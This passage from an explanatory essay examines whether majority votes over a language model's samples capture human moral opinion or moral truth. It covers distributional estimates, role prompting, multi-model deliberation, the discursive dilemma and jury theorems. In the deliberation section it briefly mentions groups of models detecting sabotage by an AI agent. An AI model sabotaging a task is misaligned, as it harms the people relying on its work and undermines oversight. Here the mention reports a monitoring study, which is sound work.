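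Russo and colleagues didn't take majority votes, but voting would have widened the average gap between models and people on the most divided dilemmas, because when people split somewhere between 50–50 and 60–40, any single verdict is at least 40 points from their opinion. On clear cases, voting could narrow the gap. If 95% of people and 85% of a model's samples favour the same verdict, a vote reduces the gap from ten points to five.

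To bring models closer to people, Russo and colleagues developed Dynamic Moral Profiling. They estimated how often people's reasons on each topic mention each of 60 values, such as autonomy or honesty. Before each sample, they drew a few values at random, in line with those frequencies, and instructed the model to judge the dilemma by them. The average gap fell from the council's 22 points to 8, a reported 64.3% improvement. On 300 further dilemmas from the forum, it fell from 24 points to 11. The second result is probably the better guide to performance elsewhere, because the value frequencies came from comments on the original dilemmas.

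The gap on the most divided dilemmas fell from 31 points to 5, but 32 coin tosses would also come within about 8 points, on average, when people split almost evenly. The overall improvement is stronger evidence, because a coin would do badly on the dilemmas where people agree.

### Asking for the spread of opinion

A simpler approach is to ask the model what share of people would give each answer. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this with drawing 500 samples at temperature 1. They used 144 short moral scenarios, which 727 Americans had rated from −4 to 4, and 36 questions about family life from a survey of 32 countries. The distances in the table are in percentage points, as before.

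| Model and questions | 500 samples | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, moral scenarios | 54 | 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini, moral scenarios | 61 | 38 |
| Qwen3 32B, moral scenarios | 63 | 55 |
| GPT-4.1, family questions | 52 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, family questions | 55 | 24 |

Asking the model directly once gave a more accurate estimate than drawing 500 samples in every row. The comparison is not quite fair for the moral scenarios, because the model was asked for its own rating when sampled and about people when asked directly. For the family questions, the model was told to answer as one randomly selected participant when sampled, and the direct estimates were still much more accurate.

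Asking directly for the shares works better with some models than others. Qwen3 32B gave a usable set of shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. It did better, with a distance of 37 points, when Dillion and colleagues asked it for the average and standard deviation of people's ratings and calculated the shares themselves.

Samples seem to be so uniform partly because of the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after this training on 59 survey questions about economics. For the largest pair, from the Olmo 3 family, the trained model's direct estimates had a distance of 18.5 points, better than the raw model's 22.3. Its samples were much worse, at 42.7 points compared with 27.4. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 27.1. Training apparently made the model better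 at describing disagreement but made its own answers less varied.

Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled the trained models at a temperature of 1.5, but this did not restore the lost variety. Raising the temperature is a poor remedy because it can also make a model seem divided on questions where people nearly all agree. A model that gives one-word answers and splits them 90–10 at temperature 1 would need a temperature of about 11 to split them 55–45. At that temperature, a 99–1 split on another question would become about 60–40.

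A model's direct estimate of people's opinions may differ from the answers it gives. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three models to predict how people in particular countries would answer questions from the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the answer a model predicted would be most common differed from the one it was most likely to give when asked to respond as a typical member of that population. A model could therefore estimate that most people in a country would help the grandparent, but still choose the child when answering as one of them.

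Good scores for direct estimates can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues prompted one model without naming a country, then compared its estimates with real answers from 66 countries and regions. Mongolia was the second-closest match, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolia probably matched so well because its answers were spread almost evenly over the options, so any estimate that was also spread out would match them fairly well.

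### When the largest group is a minority

With more than two options, the most popular answer may have the support of well under half of people. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, use the term "majority-default collapse" for putting most of the probability on one option when many people favour others. In 56.8% of the 28,763 combinations of survey question and country they examined, no option had more than 60% support. In one case the most popular option had only 30%, so any single answer would leave out at least 70% of the population, yet two existing prediction methods concentrated on a single answer.

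Their own method divides a country into groups by characteristics such as age, gender and religion, writes several perspectives for each group, and averages the opinions that a model predicts from each perspective. The predictions for countries had an average error of 0.21 with several perspectives per group and 0.31 with only one, where 0 is a perfect match. Using one perspective per group repeats the original problem on a smaller scale, because people of the same age and religion also disagree.

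Weighting the groups by their share of the population did not produce better predictions than counting them equally. Wu and colleagues found that errors tended to be larger for the bigger groups. The method can produce a more realistic spread of opinion, but its groups evidently do not represent the country accurately.

### One verdict for incompatible reasons

Even when everyone accepts the same verdict, a vote discards the reasons for it. Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house, and that morning her father asks her for a lift to a clinic. She asks a model whether she must keep her promise. In one sample, the answer is yes. In a second, the answer is no because her father's need overrides the promise, although the promise does bind her. In a third, the answer is also no, but because her friend obtained the promise with a lie and so it never bound her, even though her father's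 appointment can wait.

Suppose a model is asked three times whether a woman must keep a promise to a friend when her father has an emergency, and two of its three answers are no. Those two answers disagree about whether the promise bound her and whether the emergency would release her from it, and their reasons lead to different advice. If her father's need is what releases her, she probably owes her friend an apology and some help next week, and she should keep the promise if a neighbour can drive her father. If the promise never bound her, none of this follows. She can't learn from the majority answer alone which circumstances would change it.

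Human majorities can also form among people who vote the same way for different reasons. In *Collective Wisdom*, the philosopher Christian List gives a simplified account of the French Constituent Assembly's 1789 debate over a second legislative chamber. The reactionaries wanted to destabilize the regime and opposed a second chamber because they expected it to bring stability. The radicals wanted stability and opposed it because they expected it to destabilize the regime. Together they outvoted the moderates, though they disagreed about whether the regime should be stable and whether a second chamber would make it so.

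Research on models' moral competence has also concentrated on verdicts. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 68 evaluated verdicts and 33 asked for reasons. None tested whether a model's stated reasons were the real basis of its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasons are valuable partly because they let others predict how an agent will judge similar cases. A reason can do this only if the agent would follow it in those cases too. Keeping the reasons alongside a vote is therefore worthwhile, but a fluent explanation may still be a poor guide to the model's next answer.

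The reasons in a model's samples are also less varied than people's. In Russo and colleagues' data, the ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6% of all the values in their reasons, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Nine of the ten values were on both lists, but models relied on them far more heavily. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of mentions by models and 5.5% by people. Dynamic Moral Profiling reduced the top ten's share in models' reasons to 51.3%. Without a similar change to the prompt, the reasons saved from a hundred samples could mostly repeat the same few considerations.

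### Three consistent samples and an inconsistent majority

Counting votes on each step of the samples about the promise reveals another problem. Suppose the woman must keep her promise if and only if it binds her and no emergency overrides it.

| | The promise binds | No emergency overrides it | So she must keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sample 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Sample 3 | No | Yes | No |
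| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every sample is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is known as the discursive dilemma. It isn't visible in ordinary self-consistency, which counts only final verdicts. But if the woman asked the three questions separately and the software took a vote on each, the majority answers could be that her promise binds her, that no emergency overrides it, and that she need not keep it.

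A cleverer voting rule can't fully solve the problem. List describes a theorem that he and Franz Dietrich proved in 2007 about rules for combining judgments on connected propositions. Suppose a rule accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments, reaches a verdict on every proposition, treats all the propositions alike, and always gives consistent results. Such a rule must either always copy one particular individual's judgments or always reverse them.

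One option is to accept a proposition only if more than two-thirds of the samples support it, which leaves some questions undecided. This prevents the inconsistency in the table. Each consistent sample must reject at least one of the three majority judgments. If more than two-thirds of the samples accepted each judgment, fewer than one-third would reject each, so there would be fewer rejections than samples. Some sample would then have to accept all three, which no consistent sample can do. In this example, however, no judgment has more than two-thirds support, so the rule leaves all three questions undecided.

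The software could also take a majority vote on each of the two premises and deduce the conclusion from the results. The advice would then be that the woman should keep her promise, whereas a majority vote on the conclusion alone, using the same samples, would lead to the advice that she need not.

If the premises have correct answers, List's analysis gives some reason to vote on them. Suppose each sample is right about each premise 70% of the time, independently, and both premises are true. A single sample accepts both premises only 49% of the time, so a majority vote of eleven samples on the conclusion is right about 47% of the time. Voting on each premise and then deducing the conclusion is right 85% of the time. If one premise is false, voting on the conclusion is more accurate than voting on the premises, 98.5% compared with 93%. List notes that some people deny that a moral premise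 has a truth value independent of anyone's judgment, and this argument doesn't apply for them.

The dilemma is most likely on questions where a model's samples are divided, so the uniformity that hides minority opinion also makes it less common. If 90% of samples accept both premises and the conclusion, for example, the majority judgments are consistent. A user can also avoid the dilemma by asking all the related questions in one prompt and using the answers from a single sample, provided those answers are consistent with each other.

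### When someone needs a single answer

Some uses require one answer. The robot can run only one calming session, and giving the family a balanced discussion instead would not help them. List notes that expert panels, too, may have to reach firm judgments even when their members disagree. A majority vote is a reasonable way to choose an action because it is predictable and easy to explain. But the robot can act on the majority answer and still tell the family about the disagreement afterwards.

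The easiest addition is the vote share, such as "seven of ten samples favoured the child", because the software has already counted the samples. It could also list the main reasons on each side, which would have shown the woman that her two favourable answers depended on different facts.

A reply can instead set out several positions side by side. Russo and colleagues tested a version of their method that combines several sets of values in one explanation. A hundred people each compared its replies with ordinary ones on five dilemmas. They rated its replies as more pluralistic and about as clear and useful, but preferred them in only 51.6% of comparisons. Presenting two positions side by side can also make them look equally popular when one has very little support, so it would help to add an estimate of how many people hold each.

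The software could also abstain when the samples disagree too much. This suits questions that can wait or that a person can take over, but disagreement among samples is an unreliable trigger. In the opening example, people split 55–45, yet a rule requiring three-quarters of the samples to agree would nearly always return an answer. Asking the model how much people would disagree may work better. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-5's estimates of the spread in people's moral ratings correlated at 0.53 with the actual spread, which is accurate enough to warn that a question is contested but not to give a precise figure.

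### What a vote share measures

If 90% of a model's samples give the same answer, that doesn't mean 90% of people would agree with it. Training the model as an assistant or changing the sampling temperature can change the split even when public opinion stays the same, and drawing more samples doesn't add more people's views. Wu and colleagues warn that even their more elaborate estimates should not replace surveys or consultation with the people affected.

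A vote share also doesn't measure moral uncertainty, meaning how confident someone should be that each option is right. If a model always rates the child's claim slightly above the grandparent's, the vote will be unanimous for the child even though every sample describes a close call. Another model might split 50–50 without being uncertain, because it rates both choices as equally acceptable.

Asking the model for its confidence doesn't show what share of people hold each view either. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-5 was less confident in its moral ratings on scenarios where people disagreed more, but its confidence had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how far its rating was from the human average. Even a perfect survey wouldn't settle the moral question. If 55% of people would help the child, that doesn't make it 55% likely that helping is right.

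## Can one model's samples be made less alike?

### Less correlation can mean more error

Voting works poorly when a model's samples share their errors. One possible remedy is to make the samples more varied, but varying only the wording isn't enough. "Help the ten-year-old, who is already upset" and "The child's crisis has begun, so it comes first" share few words but give the same verdict for the same reason, so if one is wrong, both are.

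Samples that differ in their judgments may not help either. Suppose S is the shared part of the squared error and V is the noise. Averaging N samples leaves a squared error of S + V/N, as with the casino guesses, and the correlation between two samples' errors is S/(S + V). The correlation falls if S gets smaller, but it also falls if V gets larger, which only makes the answers worse. The table shows three cases with invented numbers.

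| | Shared error | Noise | Correlation | Error of one sample | Error of the average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| More randomness | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| Different perspectives | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.69 |

Extra randomness lowers the correlation from 0.90 to 0.50 but still makes the average worse. A higher temperature did roughly the same to numerical estimates in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study. Different perspectives also make each sample less accurate, but the average improves because some of the error shared by all the samples now varies and partly cancels. The answers to a given question are equally spread out in the last two rows, so comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal whether their variety helps.

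### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) give the best-known evidence that models repeat themselves. They collected about 26,000 real requests with no single right answer, chose 100, and drew 50 responses to each from every model at temperature 1. They measured the similarity of two responses by comparing their embeddings, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

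Their main example was a request for a metaphor about time. They plotted the responses of 25 models in two dimensions and saw two clusters, a large one of responses comparing time to a river and a smaller one of responses comparing it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this description. They collected 750 new responses from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. Some responses offered several metaphors. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the responses and weavers in only 13.6%, behind sculptors and pickpockets. In data the original team shared from 43 models, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The responses therefore had one dominant idea and many rare ones. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it made the problem look worse than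 it usually is. The correction matters little for majority voting, because the river wins easily under either description.

Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the baseline matters more. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with a score of about 0.11 for responses to unrelated requests. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be far more alike than that, because they share a topic and a format. In one version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues concede that the unrelated pairs only give a sense of the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas.

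Models still show some repetition under this stricter test. In one of the original experiments, 61.2% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But people repeat ideas too, such as comparing time to a river, which they have done since antiquity, and nobody has shown that models are more repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses for comparison but gave up because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

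### Asking for something different

The same study tested whether prompts can increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote the request for a metaphor in five ways and tried each version on twelve topics. In one version, they cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and in another, they told it to consider what most language models would write and then choose a different approach.

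All five versions spread the embeddings out. With the poet prompt, a single model's responses varied in more directions, with the measure of this rising from 17.4 to 28.9. Among responses that the labelling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The labelling model also failed to classify about twice as many responses as before, so both the share and the number of ideas are uncertain.

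A prompt like this could be useful for finding options, such as letting the child and the grandparent share the calming session, but it is a poor way to collect votes. A model that avoids the usual answer will also avoid it when it is right. For example, a model that followed the same instruction when asked for the capital of France would have to leave out Paris.

### Answering in different roles

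Roles are a more controlled source of variety, because each one prompts the model to approach the question differently. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MultiRole-R1, a training method based on roles. A model first proposes roles that are likely to disagree about a question, such as people of different nationalities or followers of different moral philosophies. The researchers checked and edited these roles by hand. The model then answers several times in each role, and the method keeps the role's most consistent answer. It joins the reasoning of three roles into one long chain and trains the model on 2,700 such chains. A final stage of training rewards correct answers and varied language.

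"Correct" has two meanings in this study. On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of opinion questions, each role has its own recorded answer, so two roles can disagree and both be right. A high score means the model predicts what different groups think. On ETHICS, the benchmark of mostly clear moral cases described earlier, every role's answer is scored against the same key. The table compares an ordinary request for step-by-step reasoning, a prompt that only assigns a role, and the full training method.

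| Model | ETHICS: ordinary | ETHICS: role prompt | ETHICS: trained | Opinions: ordinary | Opinions: role prompt | Opinions: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 50.8% | 66.8% | 32.6% | 41.7% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.5% | 64.2% | 75.8% | 38.4% | 44.9% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 73.6% | 77.2% | 86.0% | 36.8% | 49.9% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.3% | 70.7% | 82.0% | 42.1% | 47.6% | 51.7% |

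Role prompts helped all four models predict opinions, but on ETHICS they helped two models and hurt two, as one would expect if a role mainly specifies whose view to describe. Training helped much more on both sets, though it's unclear how much of that gain came from the roles. Some of it probably came from better general reasoning, because the trained models also improved on competition mathematics, where a change of perspective shouldn't alter the answer.

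The final stage of training also needed answer keys, which contested questions don't have. It rewarded variety in features such as vocabulary and sentence length, so it encouraged varied judgment only indirectly. The smallest Qwen model scored higher on ETHICS, at 69.5%, when trained without that reward. Even after the full training, the three roles together gave an average of only 1.4 different answers per ETHICS question, compared with 2.1 per opinion question.

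### Reporting the variation

Someone who varies the prompt can run every combination of wording and role and report how much each factor matters, rather than averaging the results into one number. Suppose a model answers the robot's dilemma a hundred times in each of six conditions and chooses the child at these rates.

| Role | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 90% | 60% |
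| Child psychologist | 95% | 80% |
| Dementia nurse | 35% | 15% |

The separate figures are more informative than the overall average of 62.5%, which on its own suggests a mild preference for the child. Changing the wording moves the average by about 22 percentage points, while changing the role moves it by up to 62.5. The family can ask why the dementia nurse's answers differ so much, and may find that only those samples mention the danger of a fall, which would give them a fact to check.

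This approach measures how much the answers vary without assuming that the variation cancels errors, so it is useful even when the average is no better than a single answer. Its main weakness is that a simulated nurse may not answer as real nurses would, so the table shows how much the model's answer depends on the role, not how much the two professions disagree.

### Copies that talk to each other

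Deliberation could in principle reduce shared error, because one copy might notice a mistake in another's argument. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) tested this in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* with three small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first answered alone. Groups of three then exchanged very short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree on an answer.

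In the first task, the models estimated how many small disks a jar contained from a photograph. In groups with one model of each kind, the average of the three separate estimates was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.8, and the estimate they agreed on after talking was wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Groups of three copies of any one model did not reliably improve. The result was similar when the models rated papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and were scored against the human reviewers' decisions. Mixed groups also improved at detecting sabotage by an AI agent and at forecasting World Cup matches, but the researchers didn't test copies on those tasks.

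A mixed group was not always the best choice. Gemini's independent estimates of the disks were more accurate than the estimates the mixed groups agreed on, so some of the benefit of talking may have come from weaker models moving towards Gemini's estimates. At reviewing papers, however, Claude was the strongest and Gemini the weakest. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues argue that a mixed group is useful because nobody has to know in advance which model is best. This is a good reason to use one when no answer key exists, but it doesn't support adding more copies of the same model.

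Copies of a model tend to move towards one verdict when they discuss contested moral questions. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 710 Reddit conflicts on which human judges had disagreed. They gave each copy some of the facts and told it to start from the view that the writer was, or wasn't, in the wrong. The copies then discussed the case for three rounds. GPT-4.1's verdicts became steadily more alike, as they would if the copies were persuading each other with good arguments.

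Two other results make that explanation less convincing. The final majority matched the verdict the model gave when asked directly in 66% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on which copies could read each other's messages. Unrelated verdicts would match about half the time if both answers were equally common, so the groups were partly returning to the model's usual view. The copies also stopped mentioning relevant facts. When all the copies of GPT-4.1 could read each other's messages, only 46.5% of the important facts still appeared in anyone's statement after three rounds, compared with 77% for Gemini 3 and 78% for Qwen 3.5. Discussion itself caused much of the loss. In a similar test on news stories, copies of GPT-4.1 lost 19% of the important facts when they only restated their positions and 68% when they discussed them.

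Telling the copies to be stubborn kept their verdicts different but preserved hardly any more facts. Disagreement that a prompt enforces doesn't show that both sides have a good case. Mixing models seemed to help more, though this may mainly reflect which models were in the group. On the news stories, a group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the important facts, compared with 36% for a group of three GPT versions. But Gemini and Qwen dropped fewer facts than GPT-4.1 even without mixing. Groups made up of a single model kept 32% (GPT-4.1), 65% (Gemini) and 72% (Qwen), an average of 56%.

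### Panels of different models

Different models should share fewer errors than copies of one model do, but they still share many. On one set of questions, Kohli's nine judge models decided whether one sentence followed from another, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth only about two independent votes, and adding similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but identifying that member required an answer key. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

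Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports much better results for mathematics. Qwen3-235B produced twelve solutions to each of 30 competition problems, and a majority vote picked the correct answer 36.7% of the time. Choosing the solution that agreed best with a panel of different models raised this to 56.7%, the most any method could have achieved by choosing among those solutions. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was only 2.6 points and could have been due to chance.

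The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Liu compared a panel with one model's vote, whereas Kohli compared a panel with the best judge. Liu accepts that a panel may not beat its strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability. Liu's panel also wasn't unusually independent. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between samples from one model and 0.47 between models from different families, and 0.47 is higher than Kohli's figure.

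Mathematics also gives wrong answers many places to scatter. Liu's model of a panel includes a rate s, the chance that a model that is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer. The probability that all M models agree on that wrong answer is

s^M × P(all M models are wrong).

Suppose four models are each right 70% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.47. Under Liu's assumptions, all four are wrong on about 11% of questions. If s is 0.3, they all give the same wrong answer on fewer than one question in a thousand. If there are only two possible answers, s has to be 1, and they give the same wrong answer whenever they are all wrong, which is still about 11% of questions. A moral dilemma with two verdicts is like this two-answer case, even if we assume that one verdict is correct. Agreement between models is therefore much weaker evidence about the child and the grandparent than about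 a competition problem.

### Choosing the voters

On a factual question, someone can choose models or roles by trying several panels on similar questions with known answers and keeping the most accurate. A contested moral question offers no such test, so whoever picks the voters partly determines the majority answer. In the example with six conditions, leaving out the dementia nurse raises the average for the child from 62.5% to 81%, and leaving out the child psychologist lowers it to 50%, though neither change adds an argument or a fact about the two people in the house.

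Asking for conflicting roles doesn't make the choice of roles neutral. If a prompt requests one role on each side and a third of any kind, the third role decides the vote. A view held by one person in a hundred can also get as many votes as one held by half the population. Giving each role votes in proportion to its share of the public would avoid this, but that is also a value judgment, because it assumes that popular views deserve more weight. The dementia nurse would then have hardly any influence on a question about dementia.

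Weighting the voters by their reliability raises the same problem. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several models rate the acceptability of 42,501 Reddit dilemmas under moral theories such as utilitarianism. Their method estimates a collective opinion and each model's reliability together, giving more influence to models whose ratings fit the collective opinion clearly and consistently. It then adjusts how the outlying models represent particular theories to bring them closer to the others. Four of the eight models they list are Llama models, and a different list could have produced a different consensus and different outliers.

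Yuan and colleagues openly aim for coherence, not truth, because they think such dilemmas rarely have an objectively correct answer. They also distinguish a plausible minority view from a misunderstanding of a theory. But their method measures both by distance from the collective opinion, so a model with an unusual but well-founded view could look unreliable.

Having another model select the perspectives would not avoid the choice either. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each response in a set of responses to open-ended requests, and found that automated raters matched the average human rating less closely where people disagreed. A model that screens perspectives for quality is therefore probably least reliable on contested questions. It is safer to fix the list of roles and models before seeing any answers, publish it with the result, and report how the majority changes when each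 voter is left out in turn.

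## Can a majority of samples be evidence of what is right?

A vote can be evidence of the correct answer only if that answer is correct regardless of the vote, as jury theorems assume. If an answer were correct just because most voters chose it, every majority would be infallible and its size would make no difference. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* notes that this assumption doesn't require moral facts independent of everyone's opinion. A society's shared norms could supply a correct answer, as long as they existed before the vote.

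The question also has to be clear. Voters in a presidential election could be choosing who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and a good answer to one question may be a bad answer to the other. The question of whom the companion robot should help is similarly ambiguous because it could be about what is right or what most people would want.

The philosopher Christoph Schamberger argues that jury theorems can't support democracy. If moral facts are independent of opinion, as moral realists hold, he doubts that voters are competent. If the community's own views determine what is correct, he argues that we can't expect voters to be both competent and sincere. He is answering Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann, who defend majority rule as a way of finding correct answers and think their defense works on either view. His argument concerns elected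 legislatures, but much of it applies to language models.

### If there are moral facts

Goodin and Spiekermann consider the competence requirement modest, because voters only have to do slightly better than a coin toss. If 600 legislators each have an independent 55% chance of being right, their majority is right more than 99% of the time. Schamberger objects that moral facts, if they exist, shouldn't change from year to year or from country to country, so legislatures this reliable should nearly always agree. But some have legalised same-sex marriage, euthanasia or certain drugs while others have refused. He concludes that the legislators are not competent on average or that some other condition of the theorem fails.

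Local circumstances may explain part of the disagreement, since higher public spending could be right for a wealthy country in a slump and wrong for a heavily indebted one. Schamberger accepts this but thinks they don't explain all of it. He imagines British and American legislators getting to know each other's countries and then permanently exchanging seats. He expects both groups would change their new country's laws a great deal, although its circumstances would be the same as before. This is only a conjecture, but it is hard to believe they would leave the laws alone.

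Schamberger's argument is strong against the claim that legislatures are nearly infallible, but weaker against the claim that they are moderately reliable. If every legislature were right 75% of the time, independently of the others, two of them would still disagree on 37.5% of yes-or-no questions. Misleading evidence circulating within a country could keep its legislature at that level of reliability even if the members reasoned well. Widespread disagreement is also compatible with democracies merely being more reliable than other governments, though Schamberger thinks his argument defeats that claim too.

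Researchers can use disagreement to test a model without an answer key. Suppose that two wordings describe the same dilemma and that only one verdict is correct. If the model gives different verdicts under the two wordings on a share d of dilemmas, at least one verdict in each of those pairs is wrong. Its average accuracy over both wordings is therefore at most

1 − d/2.

In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's Reddit study, retelling a conflict from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. If the same verdict was right for both versions, at least one verdict in each changed pair was wrong, so the models' average accuracy was at most about 88%. Some retellings may have changed what a reader could reasonably conclude, and this limit wouldn't apply to those. Although the test can reveal errors, it can't establish accuracy, because a model that makes the same mistake on both versions never changes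 its verdict.

### What easy cases can support

The best reply to doubts about moral competence is that people clearly know something about morality. Schamberger grants that Western democracies agree on abolishing slavery and protecting freedom of speech and religion, and that there are good reasons to think these decisions are correct. A model that reliably gets such cases right has probably learned something that helps with similar ones, so it is reasonable to place modest trust in its answers to ordinary questions it hasn't seen.

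A good average score is a much weaker basis for trust on contested questions than on the rest, because it can hide poor performance on the hardest ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 moral questions are contested, and a model is right on 98% of the other 900. If it is right on half of the contested questions, it scores 93.2% overall. If it is right on only 30 of them, it scores 91.2%. Even with a complete answer key, it would be hard to tell from the overall score whether the model was guessing on contested questions or usually getting them wrong.

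### If the community's view is the standard

Under moral conventionalism, a decision is correct if the community's prevailing norms recommend it. Under moral majoritarianism, it is correct if it is right from the majority's point of view. Legislators can easily be competent by these standards, because they can learn what people think from opinion polls. Schamberger objects that many legislators aren't trying to report what people think. Some follow their constituents, but others follow their conscience, their party or their idea of the national interest. A legislator who votes from conscience may match the prevailing norms only by coincidence.

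The objection is less convincing for votes by the whole public. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a view on which each person votes for what they prefer but can be mistaken about their own true preference. Under plausible conditions, a large electorate will probably find the option that most people really prefer, because the voters are the people whose preferences set the standard. A model's samples aren't members of the community, so their votes aren't tied to the community's preferences in this way.

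Mixed motives are easier to deal with in a model, because a user can ask it what most people in a particular community think. All the samples then answer the same factual question, and the answer can be checked against a survey. In Dillion and colleagues' tests, one direct estimate of this kind was more accurate than 500 sampled opinions. So if the community's view is the standard, there is little reason to count the model's own moral verdicts.

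These standards also make it hard to criticize majority opinion. If most citizens disapprove of same-sex marriage, a majoritarian has to accept that banning it is correct in that country. The standards would not help someone who asks a model whether most people around them are wrong.

### Conformity in moral majorities

Hill and Garner's *Virtue Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* examines the philosopher Neil Levy's argument that public agreement on a moral claim is evidence for it. If two friends work out the same share of a restaurant bill and a third gets a different number, the third should suspect a mistake. Levy thinks the number of people who publicly support a moral claim counts in its favour in a similar way, even if some of them want to look good.

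Hill and Garner argue that a majority is weaker evidence when people follow one another. Some people only pretend to agree. Surveys comparing direct questions with more discreet ones suggest that about 30% of Americans hid their opposition to affirmative action, and 31% hid a wish to restrict immigration. Other people come to believe what the group says. In Solomon Asch's experiments on judging the lengths of lines, participants were wrong 1% of the time without group influence and 37% after several actors had agreed on a wrong answer. A later review found that answering anonymously made no significant difference, so Hill and Garner infer that participants had come to believe the group.

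People conform on moral questions too. Hill and Garner describe an experiment by Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka in which 80% of participants changed their views when they talked with actors who disagreed with them. These participants did not go back to their original views when the researchers asked them again in private.

If one diner calculates a tip of $42 and another repeats the number without checking, the second is as likely to be right as the first but adds no evidence. Hill and Garner are correct that such copying breaks Condorcet's independence condition, but partial copying weakens the evidence from a majority without destroying it. If 60 of 100 people repeat what they have heard, the other 40 may still have judged for themselves, but an observer can't tell who they are or how many there are. Hill and Garner accept that their evidence doesn't settle how independent people's judgments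 are, and reasonably ask anyone who relies on Condorcet's theorem to provide evidence of independence.

Samples from one model aren't subject to the pressure to conform in Asch's experiments, because each is generated without access to the others. This is an advantage over debate, which made Fortuna and Bertalanič's models agree without making them much more accurate. But the samples all come from a model with the same training, so their agreement is like that of one diner's results after repeating the same calculation a hundred times.

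Conformity may also have shaped what the model learned. If people publish a respectable opinion more often than they hold it, a model trained on their writing could learn that the opinion is more widely held, or better supported, than it is. Human ratings used in training could have a similar effect if raters reward answers they think they ought to approve of. Every sample would then reflect this conformity, even though no sample influenced another.

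### What an agreed verdict is worth

A large vote reveals which way a model leans, so it is worth as much as that leaning. Suppose someone has no other reason to favour the child or the grandparent, and the model gives its usual verdict in 90% of samples. If r is the chance that its usual verdict is right, the chance that a single sample is right is

0.9r + 0.1(1 − r).

With enough samples, the majority is almost certain to be the model's usual verdict, so the chance that it is right is r.

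| Chance that the model's usual verdict is right | One sample is right | A very large majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 58% | 60% |
| 80% | 74% | 80% |
| 95% | 86% | 95% |

A majority can therefore be evidence of what is right, and somewhat better evidence than one sample, if there is already reason to trust the model on questions of that kind. The samples can't provide that reason. If a user starts out giving the model a 50% chance of being right, a unanimous vote of a thousand samples is strong evidence of how the model tends to answer, but it gives the user no information about whom the robot should help.

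### Considered judgments

Someone could make the more modest claim that a vote yields a wiser version of the model's own judgment, whether or not that judgment is morally true. People often trust what they think after a night's sleep more than what they say in a heated argument. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls called the better kind of judgment "considered", meaning that someone makes it with the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly, as the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Reflective Equilibrium* explains. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* notes that being upset, frightened, tired or intoxicated makes distorted judgment more likely.

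Voting can correct some errors that vary from sample to sample. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe that even when a problem and the evidence about it are fixed, a voter's accuracy can vary with attention, hunger or back pain. Randomness in sampling has a similar effect on a model's answers. For example, one sample may fail to account for the dementia of a grandparent described in the question, but a vote will outweigh this lapse if most samples account for it.

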